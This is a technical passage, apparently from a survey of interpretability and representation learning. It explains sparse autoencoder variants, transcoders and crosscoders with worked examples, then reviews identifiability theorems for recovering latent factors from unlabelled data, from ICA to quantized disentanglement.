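Untying the weights helps only partly. If the first latent takes the dot product of h with (1, 1/√3) instead of d₁, it correctly gives 2 for 2d₁ and 1 for d₁ + d₂, but it gives 0 for d₁ + d₃ and so misses d₁. Tilting the vector the other way reverses the problem, and no single vector gives the correct value for all three inputs. A search for the best non-negative code would get every case right, so the error comes from the one-step encoder, not the dictionary.

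The three atoms also sum to zero, so d₁ + d₂ = −d₃. The same vector could therefore mean that two features are present or that one feature has a negative value. ReLU rules out the second reading by requiring feature values to be nonnegative, but researchers impose this constraint rather than infer it from the data. Whether the data can determine the dictionary is a separate mathematical question.

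### Why an L1 penalty shrinks the code

The obvious measure of sparsity is the number of non-zero latents, ‖z‖₀ or L0. Gradient descent cannot minimise it directly, because a small change to a non-zero latent, such as from 1.3 to 1.2, leaves the count the same. The SAEs of 2023 therefore used an L1 penalty, based on the sum of the latents' absolute values, ‖z‖₁, which falls steadily as a latent approaches zero.

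The trouble is that L1 also penalises latents that ought to be active. Suppose an input is exactly a times one atom. The loss for a code z on that atom is (a − z)² + λz, and the best choice is

z = a − λ/2,

or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 2 gets a code of 1.8, and one of strength 0.5 gets 0.3. The penalty has subtracted 0.2 from both, which is a tenth of the strong feature but two fifths of the weak one. This is shrinkage, and it makes reconstructions worse even when the SAE has picked the right latents.

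Training can also lower the L1 penalty without making the codes sparser. An SAE could halve every code and double the length of every atom, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the length of every atom at 1.

### Setting the number of active latents directly

A TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, keeps the k largest entries of a and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so the values it keeps don't shrink and there is no λ to tune. But it gives every token the same number of latents, even though a comma probably needs fewer than a rare surname.

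BatchTopK relaxes the limit of k latents per input by keeping the Bk largest values across a batch of B inputs. For example, with the same three atoms, k = 1 and a batch of 2d₁, d₁ + d₂ and the zero vector, TopK would allow one latent per input. It would drop half of the code for d₁ + d₂ and leave the zero vector's place unused. BatchTopK keeps the three largest values in the batch, which are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the inputs have one, two and zero active latents.

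During training, a token's code in a BatchTopK SAE depends on the other tokens in its batch. This would be awkward for anyone studying a single sentence, so the SAE switches to a fixed threshold after training.

### Separating presence from strength

Gated SAEs attack shrinkage by computing separately whether a latent is active and how strongly:

z = 1[W_gate h + b_gate > 0] × ReLU(W_mag h + b_mag).

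A gated sparse autoencoder splits its encoder into a gate, which is 1 or 0 for each latent, and a second part that supplies the latent's value. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it can turn a latent off without reducing the value of one that stays on. Because the gate's jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, training needs an extra loss. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss, which measures how well a frozen copy of the decoder can reconstruct the activation from the gate's values before the jump.

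JumpReLU SAEs reach a similar result with less machinery. Each latent has its own learned threshold θᵢ, and

zᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty is L0 itself. In the one-atom calculation, leaving the latent off adds a² to the loss, and turning it on adds λ, whatever its value. With λ = 0.4, the latent should be on when a exceeds about 0.63, and its value should then equal a. A feature of strength 2 is therefore coded as 2, and one of strength 0.5 is coded as 0.

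Researchers train the thresholds with a straight-through estimator, which replaces the missing gradient with an estimate based on values close to the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues found that using a wide zone around the threshold gave sparse codes with poor reconstructions, while a narrow one made the estimates so noisy that the thresholds failed to train.

McDougall and colleagues made the penalty proportional to (‖z‖₀ − L*)², where L* is the target number of active latents. This gives JumpReLU some of the convenience of TopK without forcing every token to use the same number of latents. They also added a second penalty on latents that are active too often, and an aggressive version of it removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

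Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU, which one of them, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, developed, because it had given slightly better reconstructions than the alternatives at the same sparsity. Barez and colleagues agree that it has the best reported reconstructions but add that such gains do not reliably carry over to other tasks. Few comparisons have checked whether different methods differ more than two seeds of the same method do. TopK is a reasonable choice for anyone without the compute for extensive tuning.

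### Matryoshka dictionaries

Sparsity penalties can also damage the dictionary itself. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" along perpendicular unit vectors s and t, so that the token "short" has the activation s + t. A dictionary with atoms s and t needs two active latents to reconstruct it. If the second atom is (s + t)/√2 instead, one latent with a value of √2 is enough. The L0 penalty falls from 2λ to λ, and the L1 penalty from 2λ to about 1.41λ, with no loss of accuracy. Training the SAE with either penalty therefore favors leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short", even though the word starts with S. In this failure, called absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs where the general one applies.

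A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, counters this by training several dictionaries inside one another. It picks sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < M and requires the first m₁ latents to rebuild the activation alone, then the first m₂, and so on. In its usual form the loss is

Σₖ ‖h − ĥₖ‖² + λS(z),

where ĥₖ uses only the first mₖ latents. If the smallest dictionary contains s but nothing for "short", then keeping s silent on that word costs it a squared error of 2, while a value of 1 reduces the error to 1. The general latent now has a reason to stay active, and a later latent can add what is specific to "short".

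McDougall and colleagues used this method for Gemma 3. Latents early in the order tended to be active more often than later ones, as expected if the early ones were more general. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, by the same team, cites earlier evidence that the method reduces absorption. The technical paper leaves open whether it also helps with splitting, where one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

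### Transcoders

An SAE describes the vector at one point in a model but not how the model computed it. If a latent for "capital of France" is active before an MLP and one for "Paris" is active after it, the connection between them still runs through thousands of polysemantic neurons.

A transcoder replaces the MLP with something easier to follow. It has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict its output:

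z = σ(Wh_in + b), ĥ_out = Dz + c.

The loss compares ĥ_out with the true output. Suppose a transcoder latent i in one layer has the atom dᵢ, and a latent j in a later layer reads the residual stream with the encoder vector wⱼ. If the researcher holds the attention patterns and the normalisation of the activations fixed, the direct contribution of i to j is simply

zᵢ(wⱼ·dᵢ).

If zᵢ = 2 and the dot product is 0.3, latent i adds 0.6 to the value compared with latent j's threshold. Researchers can add up these contributions to draw a graph of how one set of latents leads to another and finally to the predicted word.

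Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and using latents for that part is wasteful. Skip transcoders therefore model it directly by adding a linear term, W_skip h_in, to the prediction. McDougall and colleagues found that this improved reconstruction at the same number of active latents.

Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A feature that matters in ten layers then needs one latent, where separate transcoders might need ten. This requires a separate decoder from each layer to itself and to every later layer, or 171 decoders for a model with 18 layers, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the depth. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

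The faithfulness of these replacements depends on how much of the original model remains. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which cross-layer transcoders replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model. The altered model gave the same most likely next token as the original for only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the two match exactly on a given prompt by reusing the original attention patterns and adding back each layer's error, but this guarantees the match, so it isn't evidence that the latents captured the computation.

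### Crosscoders

A crosscoder finds one code for several activation vectors at once. For layers l = 1 to L, it computes

z = ReLU(Σₗ Wₗhₗ + b), ĥₗ = Dₗz + cₗ.

Each latent has one value shared across layers but a different atom in each layer. The sparsity penalty multiplies that value by the summed lengths of the latent's atoms, so the penalty is larger for latents that write to many layers. Sharing latents across layers suits features that persist in the residual stream. Separate SAEs would find such a feature again in each layer, and the copies would then have to be matched up. Sharing also helps when a model builds a feature gradually over several layers, so that it isn't clear in any single layer.

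The vectors can also come from two models, such as a language model before and after further training. A latent with a long atom for each model suggests a feature they share. If one of the atoms is near zero, the latent may represent a feature that the further training added or removed.

In an ordinary crosscoder, a latent can use activations from a late layer to help reconstruct those of an early one, although the model computes in the opposite order. McDougall and colleagues trained "weakly causal" crosscoders, in which each latent reads from a single layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. They used four layers per model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through, and built the starting dictionary from their single-layer SAEs. Joining those SAEs gave many near-copies of the same latent, so they went through the layers in order and skipped any latent that closely resembled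 one they had already taken.

### Measuring a reconstruction

Researchers usually report three numbers for a trained SAE. The first is the average number of active latents per token, also called L0. The second is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. Variance explained is 1 − FVU.

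Variance explained can make a reconstruction look more accurate than it is. Suppose the data for the three-atom SAE consist of d₁ + d₂, d₂ + d₃ and d₁ + d₃ in equal numbers. Their mean is zero, and the SAE reconstructs each at half its length. The squared error is then a quarter of the squared length, so the SAE explains 75% of the variance even though every active value is half its correct size.

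Very large activations distort the figure too. If one vector in a thousand is 100 times as long as the others, it accounts for about 91% of the total squared length, and an SAE that rebuilt only that vector would score about 91%. *Qwen-Scope* removed extremely long vectors before training. In two of the models, most of these vectors came from the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the exact cutoff was not published. For 44 other released SAEs, it reports the unexplained variance both in total and for what it calls "content".

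The third number, delta loss, is how much the language model's prediction loss rises when researchers replace h with ĥ and run the rest of the model. Prediction loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p falls from 50% to 45% for one token, the loss on that token rises by about 0.11.

Variance explained and delta loss can disagree. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on chat versions of Qwen3 with targets of 80 and 160 active latents. The higher target barely changed the variance explained but generally reduced the delta loss. Small errors evidently affect the model's predictions when they fall in directions that later layers use. McDougall and colleagues responded to this mismatch by briefly retraining some of their SAEs with an added penalty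 on changes to the model's predictions.

Delta loss is also hard to compare between places in a model. Lieberum and colleagues found it consistently higher for the residual stream than for attention or MLP outputs. Their explanation is that later layers receive everything through the residual stream, whereas a single attention or MLP output is a small part of it. He and colleagues found attention outputs the hardest to replace. These results suggest that neither pattern is general, though they do not directly contradict each other because the studies used different models and recorded attention at different points (before its final linear step for Gemma 2 and after it for Qwen3).

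### How large the dictionaries are

The table lists three suites of SAEs from 2025 and 2026. Widths are per dictionary.

| Source | Language models | Sparsity method | Latents | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7 to 35 billion | TopK | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
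| He and colleagues | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7 to 8 billion | JumpReLU | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 |

The dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* have 16 to 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. For Qwen3-8B, the dictionary encodes an activation of 4,096 numbers using about 65,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 (roughly one in a thousand) are active.

More latents are not always better. He et al. found that for attention outputs, dictionaries of 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than dictionaries of 16,000 with the same number active. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends about 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active, for finding latents related to a particular behaviour. It suggests that 16,000 may be enough for tracing computations with transcoders, because the computing resources needed for the analysis grow quickly with the number of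 latents.

Training at this scale still takes a lot of storage and computation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the public announcement of the Gemma 3 suite, reports a total of about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters, many times the number in the largest model studied.

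## Proofs about when unlabelled data determine the factors

Allen's theorem gives one set of conditions under which pictures alone determine their factors. Several theorems prove that without any conditions, no number of pictures is enough, and others show which extra information or assumptions make recovery possible.

### What counts as the same answer

A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data. No VAE meets this definition strictly, because swapping two latents along with their decoder weights leaves every picture unchanged. Identifiability theorems therefore specify which differences between parameter settings they allow.

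Some theorems guarantee recovery only up to linear mixing, meaning that the learned code is ẑ = Az + b, where z holds the true factors and A can be any invertible matrix. Others guarantee recovery up to permutation and rescaling, so each learned latent depends on one factor, but the latents' order, signs and scales are arbitrary. Many of these also allow a latent to be a nonlinear function of its factor, such as the logarithm of an object's size.

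The 45-degree mixture of colour and size from the earlier example is linear, so it counts as a correct answer under any theorem that allows linear mixing. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that such a theorem guarantees that the code captures the true factors, but not that it separates them. The factors are recovered only when the code matches them up to permutation and rescaling. Linear identifiability is still useful because it turns a nonlinear problem into a linear one that another method may be able to solve.

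Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two properties that earlier work tended to treat as one. Statistical identifiability means that every training run that reaches the lowest possible loss gives the same representation, up to the tolerated changes. Structural identifiability means that these runs also recover the true factors. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability because two representations that each lie within ε of the truth, after reordering and sign flips, lie within 2ε of each other.

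Agreement between runs does not show that they have recovered the true factors. In the earlier example, colour (c) moves the image along (3, 1) and size (s) moves it along (−3, 1). A VAE with a linear decoder should find (c − s)/√2 and (c + s)/√2 in every successful run, so the runs would agree perfectly even though none would have a latent for colour.

Agreement between runs is much easier to study than agreement with the true factors. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, note that researchers can measure the first on real data but not the second, because the true factors are unknown. They call the first a prerequisite for the second, so poor agreement between runs counts against a method, but good agreement does not show that it found the true factors.

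### Linear mixtures of non-Gaussian sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes data of the form x = Az, where A is unknown and the entries of z are independent. It first whitens the data, making the coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Only a rotation, possibly with a reflection, then remains unknown, and ICA looks for the one that makes the coordinates independent. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this recovers the entries of z, up to order and scale, if they are non-Gaussian.

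Suppose colour and size are independent and uniform, scaled to variance 1, so each runs from about −1.73 to 1.73. Plotted against each other, they fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes it a diamond, and the new coordinates are not independent, because when one is at its maximum of about 2.45, the other must be 0.

ICA algorithms often search for the least Gaussian coordinates, because adding independent variables tends to make them more Gaussian. One measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian. It is −1.2 for the uniform factors and −0.6 for their 45-degree mixtures, so the search would rotate the code back to the factors. If colour and size were Gaussian, their plot would be a round cloud with an excess kurtosis of 0 in every direction, and the search could not recover the factors.

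### Why nonlinear mixing breaks this

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that the result does not carry over to nonlinear mixing, because nonlinear functions can make the coordinates independent in too many ways for independence to determine the factors.

A standard construction produces independent variables that differ from the original factors. Let the factors c and s be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the data be x₁ = c + s and x₂ = c. Define y₁ as the fraction of all inputs with a smaller x₁, and y₂ as the fraction with a smaller x₂ among inputs that have the same x₁. For c = 0.2 and s = 0.3, y₁ is 0.125, the probability that c + s is below 0.5. Among inputs with c + s = 0.5, c is uniform between 0 and 0.5, so y₂ is 0.4.

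By construction, y₁ is uniform, and y₂ is uniform whatever the value of y₁, so the two are independent. They also determine x₁ and x₂ exactly, but each depends on both colour and size. A method that tests only for independent coordinates therefore has no basis for choosing c and s over y₁ and y₂.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved a result of this kind for disentanglement. For any two or more independent factors z whose joint distribution has a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z and, at almost every point, every coordinate of f(z) changes with every coordinate of z.

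For two standard Gaussian factors, the 45-degree rotation is such a function. Let

a = (c − s)/√2 and b = (c + s)/√2.

The variables a and b each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Since uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent, a and b have the same joint distribution as c and s. Yet changing only colour changes both a and b, and so does changing only size.

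A decoder that takes a and b and first undoes the rotation therefore produces the same pictures, with the same probabilities, as one that takes c and s. A code that is disentangled for one set of factors is entangled for the other, and the pictures don't show which set is the true one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, stress that this is true even with infinite data, although even simple supervised methods would then converge on the right answer.

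Uniform factors can also be mixed without changing their distribution, although simply rotating them would turn a square into a diamond. The proof converts each uniform variable to a Gaussian one by matching percentiles, rotates the pair, and converts the results back. For example, colour 0.9 and size 0.5 become 1.28 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. If size then rises to 0.9 while colour stays the same, the new coordinates become 0.50 and 0.97. Both coordinates have changed although only size did, but over the whole dataset they are still independent and uniform.

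This is consistent with linear ICA. For uniform factors, the function f bends the square, and a neural network can undo the bending but a linear decoder cannot.

The theorem covers independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues proved in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) that the problem arises with any prior that is the same for every input, whether or not it treats the latents as independent.

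### Does the theorem apply to real data?

One objection to the impossibility theorem is that it allows any generator, while real images come from a much narrower class of processes. A decoder that has to undo a transformation of its inputs before generating an image seems like a contrived description of the world, and a learning method might avoid it.

Locatello and colleagues accept that real generators may have structure that a suitable method could exploit, and they do not claim that disentanglement is impossible in practice. They reply that researchers must then state what that structure is. A method needs an inductive bias that makes it settle on one solution, and the data must have structure that makes this solution the true one.

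I think the objection succeeds if the theorem is read as a ban, but the reply is more important.

 

A VAE's diagonal noise leads it to align its latent dimensions with particular axes. Zietlow and colleagues added faint patterns to the images, leaving the factors unchanged, and the VAEs then aligned with axes that did not match those factors.

### An observed variable that shifts the factors

Khemakhem and colleagues restore identifiability by giving the model a second observation u with each input, such as a class label or a time index. Their model, iVAE, assumes that the factors are independent once u is known and that their distributions change with u.

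Suppose u records whether a picture was taken indoors or outdoors. Indoors, colour and size are both Gaussian with variance 1. Outdoors, colour has variance 4 and size still has variance 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes no difference to the indoor pictures, but outdoors the rotated coordinates have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are not independent and the rotated code does not fit the model.

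A change in the means alone would not be enough to identify the factors. If colour had a mean of 3 outdoors and a variance of 1 everywhere, the rotated coordinates would both have a mean of about 2.1 outdoors and would still be independent with variance 1. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that Gaussian factors cannot be recovered from their linear mixtures when only their means change with u.

Ruling out every nonlinear remixing requires more than two groups. With n factors and k adjustable quantities for each, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u at which those quantities vary in sufficiently different ways. Five Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change would require 11 values. The decoder must also map different codes to different noise-free pictures. These conditions, with some technical ones, determine the factors up to linear mixing of simple functions of them (for Gaussians,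 z and z²). If k is at least 2, further smoothness conditions reduce the linear mixing to a permutation, so each latent is a possibly curved function of one factor. If k is 1, the simple function for each factor must also rise in some places and fall in others, as z² does.

A VAE trained with this prior finds the right answer given infinite data, perfect optimisation and an encoder flexible enough to represent the exact distribution of codes for each input. In simulations with five sources, iVAE's latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources. The published paper also included a proof for discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error and withdrew that proof.

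The theorem requires u for every input. Labels and time stamps are common, but Mita, Filippone and Michiardi (2020), in *An Identifiable Double VAE For Disentangled Representations*, consider this requirement impractical for many applications and propose a variant for data where only some inputs have u. The theorem also assumes that the factors are independent given u, which is restrictive. Komanduri and colleagues drop this assumption to model causal relations between factors, such as a light and a pendulum together determining the position of a shadow, but their method needs the graph of which factor affects which, as well as labels that correspond to the factors.

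### Pairs of inputs that share factors

Pairs of pictures that differ in exactly one factor can replace labels, even if nobody records which factor changed. Between the two pictures in a pair, only one coordinate of the true code changes, whereas both coordinates change if the code is rotated by 45 degrees. A method that allows only one latent to change per pair therefore rules out the rotated code.

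The argument also works for nonlinear mixing by any smooth, invertible function from the true factors to the learned latents. If a small change in one factor always moves exactly one latent, each column of the function's Jacobian has a single non-zero entry. Invertibility requires those entries to be in different rows, and smoothness prevents their positions from changing across the space. Each latent therefore depends on exactly one factor. The factors need not be independent, but the pairs must cover every factor and every part of the space.

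The data determine less when every pair shares the same factor. If the two pictures in each pair have the same colour but differ in size and position, a latent that never changes within a pair can depend only on colour. The other latents may still mix size and position, and may even depend on colour. For example, they could be the size and position coordinates rotated by an angle that increases with redness.

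Rui Shu and colleagues (2020) call a latent consistent if it stays fixed whenever its factor does, and restricted if changing its factor leaves the other latents unchanged. In the example, the colour latent is consistent but not restricted. Mita and colleagues note that full disentanglement requires both properties for every latent.

Suitable pairs might come from neighbouring video frames, photographs of one object from several angles, or a robot that moves one thing at a time. Artificially altered copies of a picture are easier to produce, and contrastive learning trains a network to give two such versions of one picture similar codes. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Zimmermann and colleagues showing that this training can recover the factors up to rotation, reflection and shifts. The theorem assumes that the alterations disturb the factors equally in all directions, which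 nobody can check without knowing the factors. Such alterations have no preferred axes, so it makes sense that the rotation remains undetermined.

### Order in time

A sequence contains information that shuffled pictures lack. Suppose colour and size are independent standard Gaussians at every moment, but colour changes slowly and size changes quickly. Colour has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one step earlier, and size has a correlation of 0.5. Any single frame is compatible with the 45-degree rotation. Across frames, though, the covariance between one rotated coordinate now and the other one step earlier is

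(0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2.

For independent processes it would be 0, so the rotated code is wrong. If both factors had a correlation of 0.9, the difference would vanish and the order would not help, because time separates these factors only when they change at different speeds.

This calculation handles rotations. For nonlinear mixing, Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proposed time-contrastive learning in 2016. It divides a recording into segments and trains a classifier to recognise which segment an observation came from. The segment number acts as the variable u, and the classifier can exploit changes in the sources' distributions between segments. In theory, perfect classification requires the classifier to learn those distributions, which reveals the sources up to simple transformations.

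With finite data, the classifier in time-contrastive learning may find a shortcut. Khemakhem and colleagues built a dataset in which the average of one observed variable differed so much between segments that the classifier could identify them from that average alone. It classified the segments accurately, but the method did not recover the sources. iVAE, which has to model the whole distribution of the data, did not have this problem.

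Video, brain recordings and other sensor data are naturally ordered in time. The proofs still need substantial assumptions about them, since two factors that always speed up and slow down together may remain mixed.

### Interventions

An intervention changes the process that generates one factor. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard interventions, which set a factor to a constant, from soft ones, which change how it depends on its causes.

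Hard interventions can recover the factors when only linear mixing remains. Let ẑ = Az, where z are the true factors and ẑ the learned latents, and suppose an experimenter fixes colour while the other factors vary freely. Any weighted sum of the learned latents that is constant in the new data must give the other factors zero weight, so it equals colour up to scale. Repeating this for every factor recovers them all, even if they were correlated before the intervention.

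When the mixing is nonlinear, fixing colour at one value is not enough to recover it. If the experimenter only sets colour c to 0, a latent equal to c(1 + s²) stays constant, even though it varies with size s at every other value of c. Setting colour to many values and recording which pictures share a value rules this out, because the latent must then be constant within each set of pictures.

Soft interventions resemble the indoor and outdoor pictures, but here u records which experiment produced the data. If an experiment changes the variance of colour from 1 to 4, the same covariance calculation rules out the rotated code.

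Interventions are practical in laboratories, robotics and simulators. Biologists, for example, can switch off a chosen gene and photograph the cells. Interventions are much harder to obtain for ordinary photographs. Data from before and after an intervention also differ from matched pairs that show the same case with and without it. Komanduri and colleagues call such pairs counterfactual in their survey. The pairs are more informative but usually impossible to observe, since nobody can photograph the same cell at the same moment with the gene on and off.

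### Limits on the mixing function

The remaining option is to restrict the decoder. Linear ICA is the extreme case, since it requires the decoder to be linear. Allen's conditions restrict the Jacobian of a nonlinear decoder. A third approach requires the decoder to preserve distances, so that moving the code by a given amount always changes the picture by the same amount.

If two such decoders produce the same pictures, the function from one code to the other also preserves distances, so it can only combine rotations, reflections and shifts. The bending in the impossibility theorem does not preserve distances. In the uniform example, the steps from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5) and from there to (0.9, 0.9) are each 0.4 long, but in the bent coordinates they are about 0.45 and 0.35. With bending ruled out, ICA can remove the rotation if the factors are independent and non-Gaussian.

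Real decoders do not preserve distances exactly. Nelson and colleagues therefore prove a version for decoders that locally stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If separate training runs produce the same outputs, their internal codes match up to rotation, reflection and shifts, with an error of at most

C√(2L + L²),

where C does not depend on the model. The square root makes this demanding. For L = 0.01 it is already 0.14, and for L = 0.1 it is 0.46. A further theorem shows that ICA can reduce the remaining freedom to order and sign without losing control of the error.

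These results concern agreement between runs and need few assumptions about how the data arose. To prove agreement with the true factors, Nelson and colleagues further assume that the true generator also nearly preserves distances, that its factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the model reconstructs its inputs perfectly.

They illustrate the assumption about the generator with a white square on a black background. At a fixed size, moving the square changes the picture at a constant rate. But larger squares have longer edges, and moving one four times as wide changes the picture twice as much, so the generator is far from preserving distances. The theorem can still apply if the sizes stay within limits, but its guarantee becomes loose. As with Allen's theorem, even simple pictures of moving shapes can fit the assumptions poorly.

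### What the theorems imply for language models

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation vector with a vector for that token. As with the word vectors discussed earlier, an invertible linear transformation of the activations leaves every score unchanged if the token vectors change to compensate. Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that, with sufficiently varied data, the final activations of two such models that make identical predictions can differ only by a linear transformation.

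According to Nelson and colleagues, Nielsen and colleagues found in 2025 that two models can have different final activations when their predictions are close in KL divergence but not identical. Nielsen and colleagues also found another measure of distance for which similar predictions do imply similar activations. The 2026 theorem on nearly distance-preserving functions extends such guarantees to earlier layers if the rest of the network distorts distances only slightly.

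A linear transformation can spread one feature over many coordinates. Even if the representations of two language models matched perfectly up to a linear transformation, that would not determine which directions are features, so methods that try to find them need a further assumption, such as sparsity.

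## Proofs and methods for factors with discrete values

The theorems so far concern recovering each factor's value, up to changes such as reordering and rescaling. Barin-Pacela and colleagues aim to recover only the bin each value falls in. This requires neither labels nor statistically independent factors, even when an unknown smooth, invertible function has mixed the factors.

### Why a coarse answer can survive

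Exact recovery fails because a smooth map can move points along curves of equal density without changing the overall distribution, as when two standard Gaussian factors are rotated. Simon Buchholz and colleagues showed in 2022 that knowing the factors' distribution exactly does not solve this problem.

A jump in the density limits this sliding. Stretching the space around a point lowers the density there, but at a jump a smooth map stretches both sides equally. If the density was four times as high on one side before the mapping, it is still four times as high afterwards. The map can therefore bend the border, but cannot erase it or create a new one.

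Suppose colour c and size s both run from 0 to 1, with a border at 0.5 for each. Small bluish objects make up 40% of the pictures, small reddish ones 10%, large bluish ones 20% and large reddish ones 30%, spread evenly within each group. The factors are dependent, because 40% of objects are reddish and 50% are large, so independence would make 20% of them both, not 30%. Crossing c = 0.5 from bluish to reddish cuts the density to a quarter among small objects and raises it by half among large ones. The jump differs in size and direction, but it is always at c = 0.5. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call this an independent discontinuity, though only the position of the jump has to be independent of the other factors.

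Now bend the grid by recording

x₁ = c + s² and x₂ = s + x₁.

x₁ and x₂ each depend on both factors. In a plot of x₁ against x₂, the border between small and large becomes the slanted line x₂ = x₁ + 0.5, and the border between bluish and reddish becomes the curve x₁ = 0.5 + (x₂ − x₁)². Both borders remain visible as sharp changes in the density of points. The theorem guarantees that any smooth, invertible map that makes the borders straight and parallel to the axes recovers the four cells, though it may swap the axes or reverse either one.

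The position inside a cell is lost. For example, the learned latents could be s itself and

c′ = c + 0.1 sin(2πc) sin(2πs).

The added term is zero at c = 0.5, so the border stays in place. But a colour of 0.25 becomes 0.35 when the size is 0.25, and 0.15 when the size is 0.75. The colour latent still depends on size, though never enough to move a picture into the wrong colour bin.

With more borders, the proof must also establish which ones belong to the same factor. Two borders of one factor, such as c = 0.3 and c = 0.7, never cross, and no invertible map can make them cross. The theorem also requires a "backbone", a set of borders, one for each factor, that meet at a single point and each cross every border of the other factors. These crossings show which borders belong to the same factor. The order of each factor's borders then follows, up to reversal, because a border that lies between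 two others stays between them under the map.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the mixing function in that theorem need not be smooth. That function matches percentiles, and the rate at which percentiles rise changes abruptly wherever the density jumps, so the function has kinks there. A kink can remove a jump in density, because stretching everything on one side of a border by a factor of two halves the density on that side. Smoothness is therefore a substantial assumption, and neural networks with ReLU units do not automatically satisfy it.

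### Whether real data contain such jumps

The theorem needs at least one jump for every factor and no diagonal jumps. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that physical equilibrium can produce jumps parallel to the axes. For example, people and most objects either stand or lie, and are seldom tilted at 45 degrees, whatever the background colour. In NASA's catalogue of planets outside the solar system, they found that the places where the density changes steeply with stellar magnitude and planet radius form a grid parallel to the axes. They report similar alignment in motion-capture data.

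These examples make sharp changes plausible, but the theorem requires true discontinuities, which no finite sample can distinguish from very steep slopes. The position of a change can also depend on other factors. For example, a cone lying on its side rests at an angle set by its shape, so the preferred tilt shifts as the shape varies. The exoplanet plot suggests that suitable grids exist, but it starts from factors that astronomers had already separated, so it does not test whether a method could find a grid in raw pictures.

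### Training a network to find the jumps

The original paper tested a training criterion only on linear mixtures. The criterion recovered the grid when the factors were dependent, while linear ICA left the grid rotated and sheared. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nonlinear mixing with a method called Cliff.

Cliff estimates the density of the latents by placing a small Gaussian bump on each data point and averaging. Jumps then appear as steep slopes, or cliffs. The loss has three terms:

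- For each latent, Cliff measures how steep the density is at each value and penalises steepness that is spread out. A border parallel to an axis produces one sharp cliff, while a diagonal border blurs into a gentle slope.
- For each pair of latents, it compares the cliffs in one latent at several values of the other, and penalises cliffs that change position.
- A third term pushes each latent towards a uniform distribution, because otherwise the network could produce an infinitely steep density by sending every input to the same point.

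The table gives means and standard errors. MCC is the average correlation between the true factors and their matching latents, and D is high when each latent helps predict only one factor. Both have a maximum of 100.

| Data | Score | Cliff | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial factors | MCC | 94.1 ± 0.9 | IOSS 91.6 ± 0.8 |
| Pictures of two balls | MCC | 71.1 ± 3.0 | IOSS 60.5 ± 5.6; additive decoder 37.8 ± 3.5 |
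| Shapes3D | D | 80.3 ± 2.6 | HFS 70.6 ± 4.8; β-VAE 69.7 ± 3.5 |

IOSS and HFS both encourage each latent to have the same range whatever values the other latents take. An additive decoder generates parts of the image separately and sums them, which fails when balls in the image overlap.

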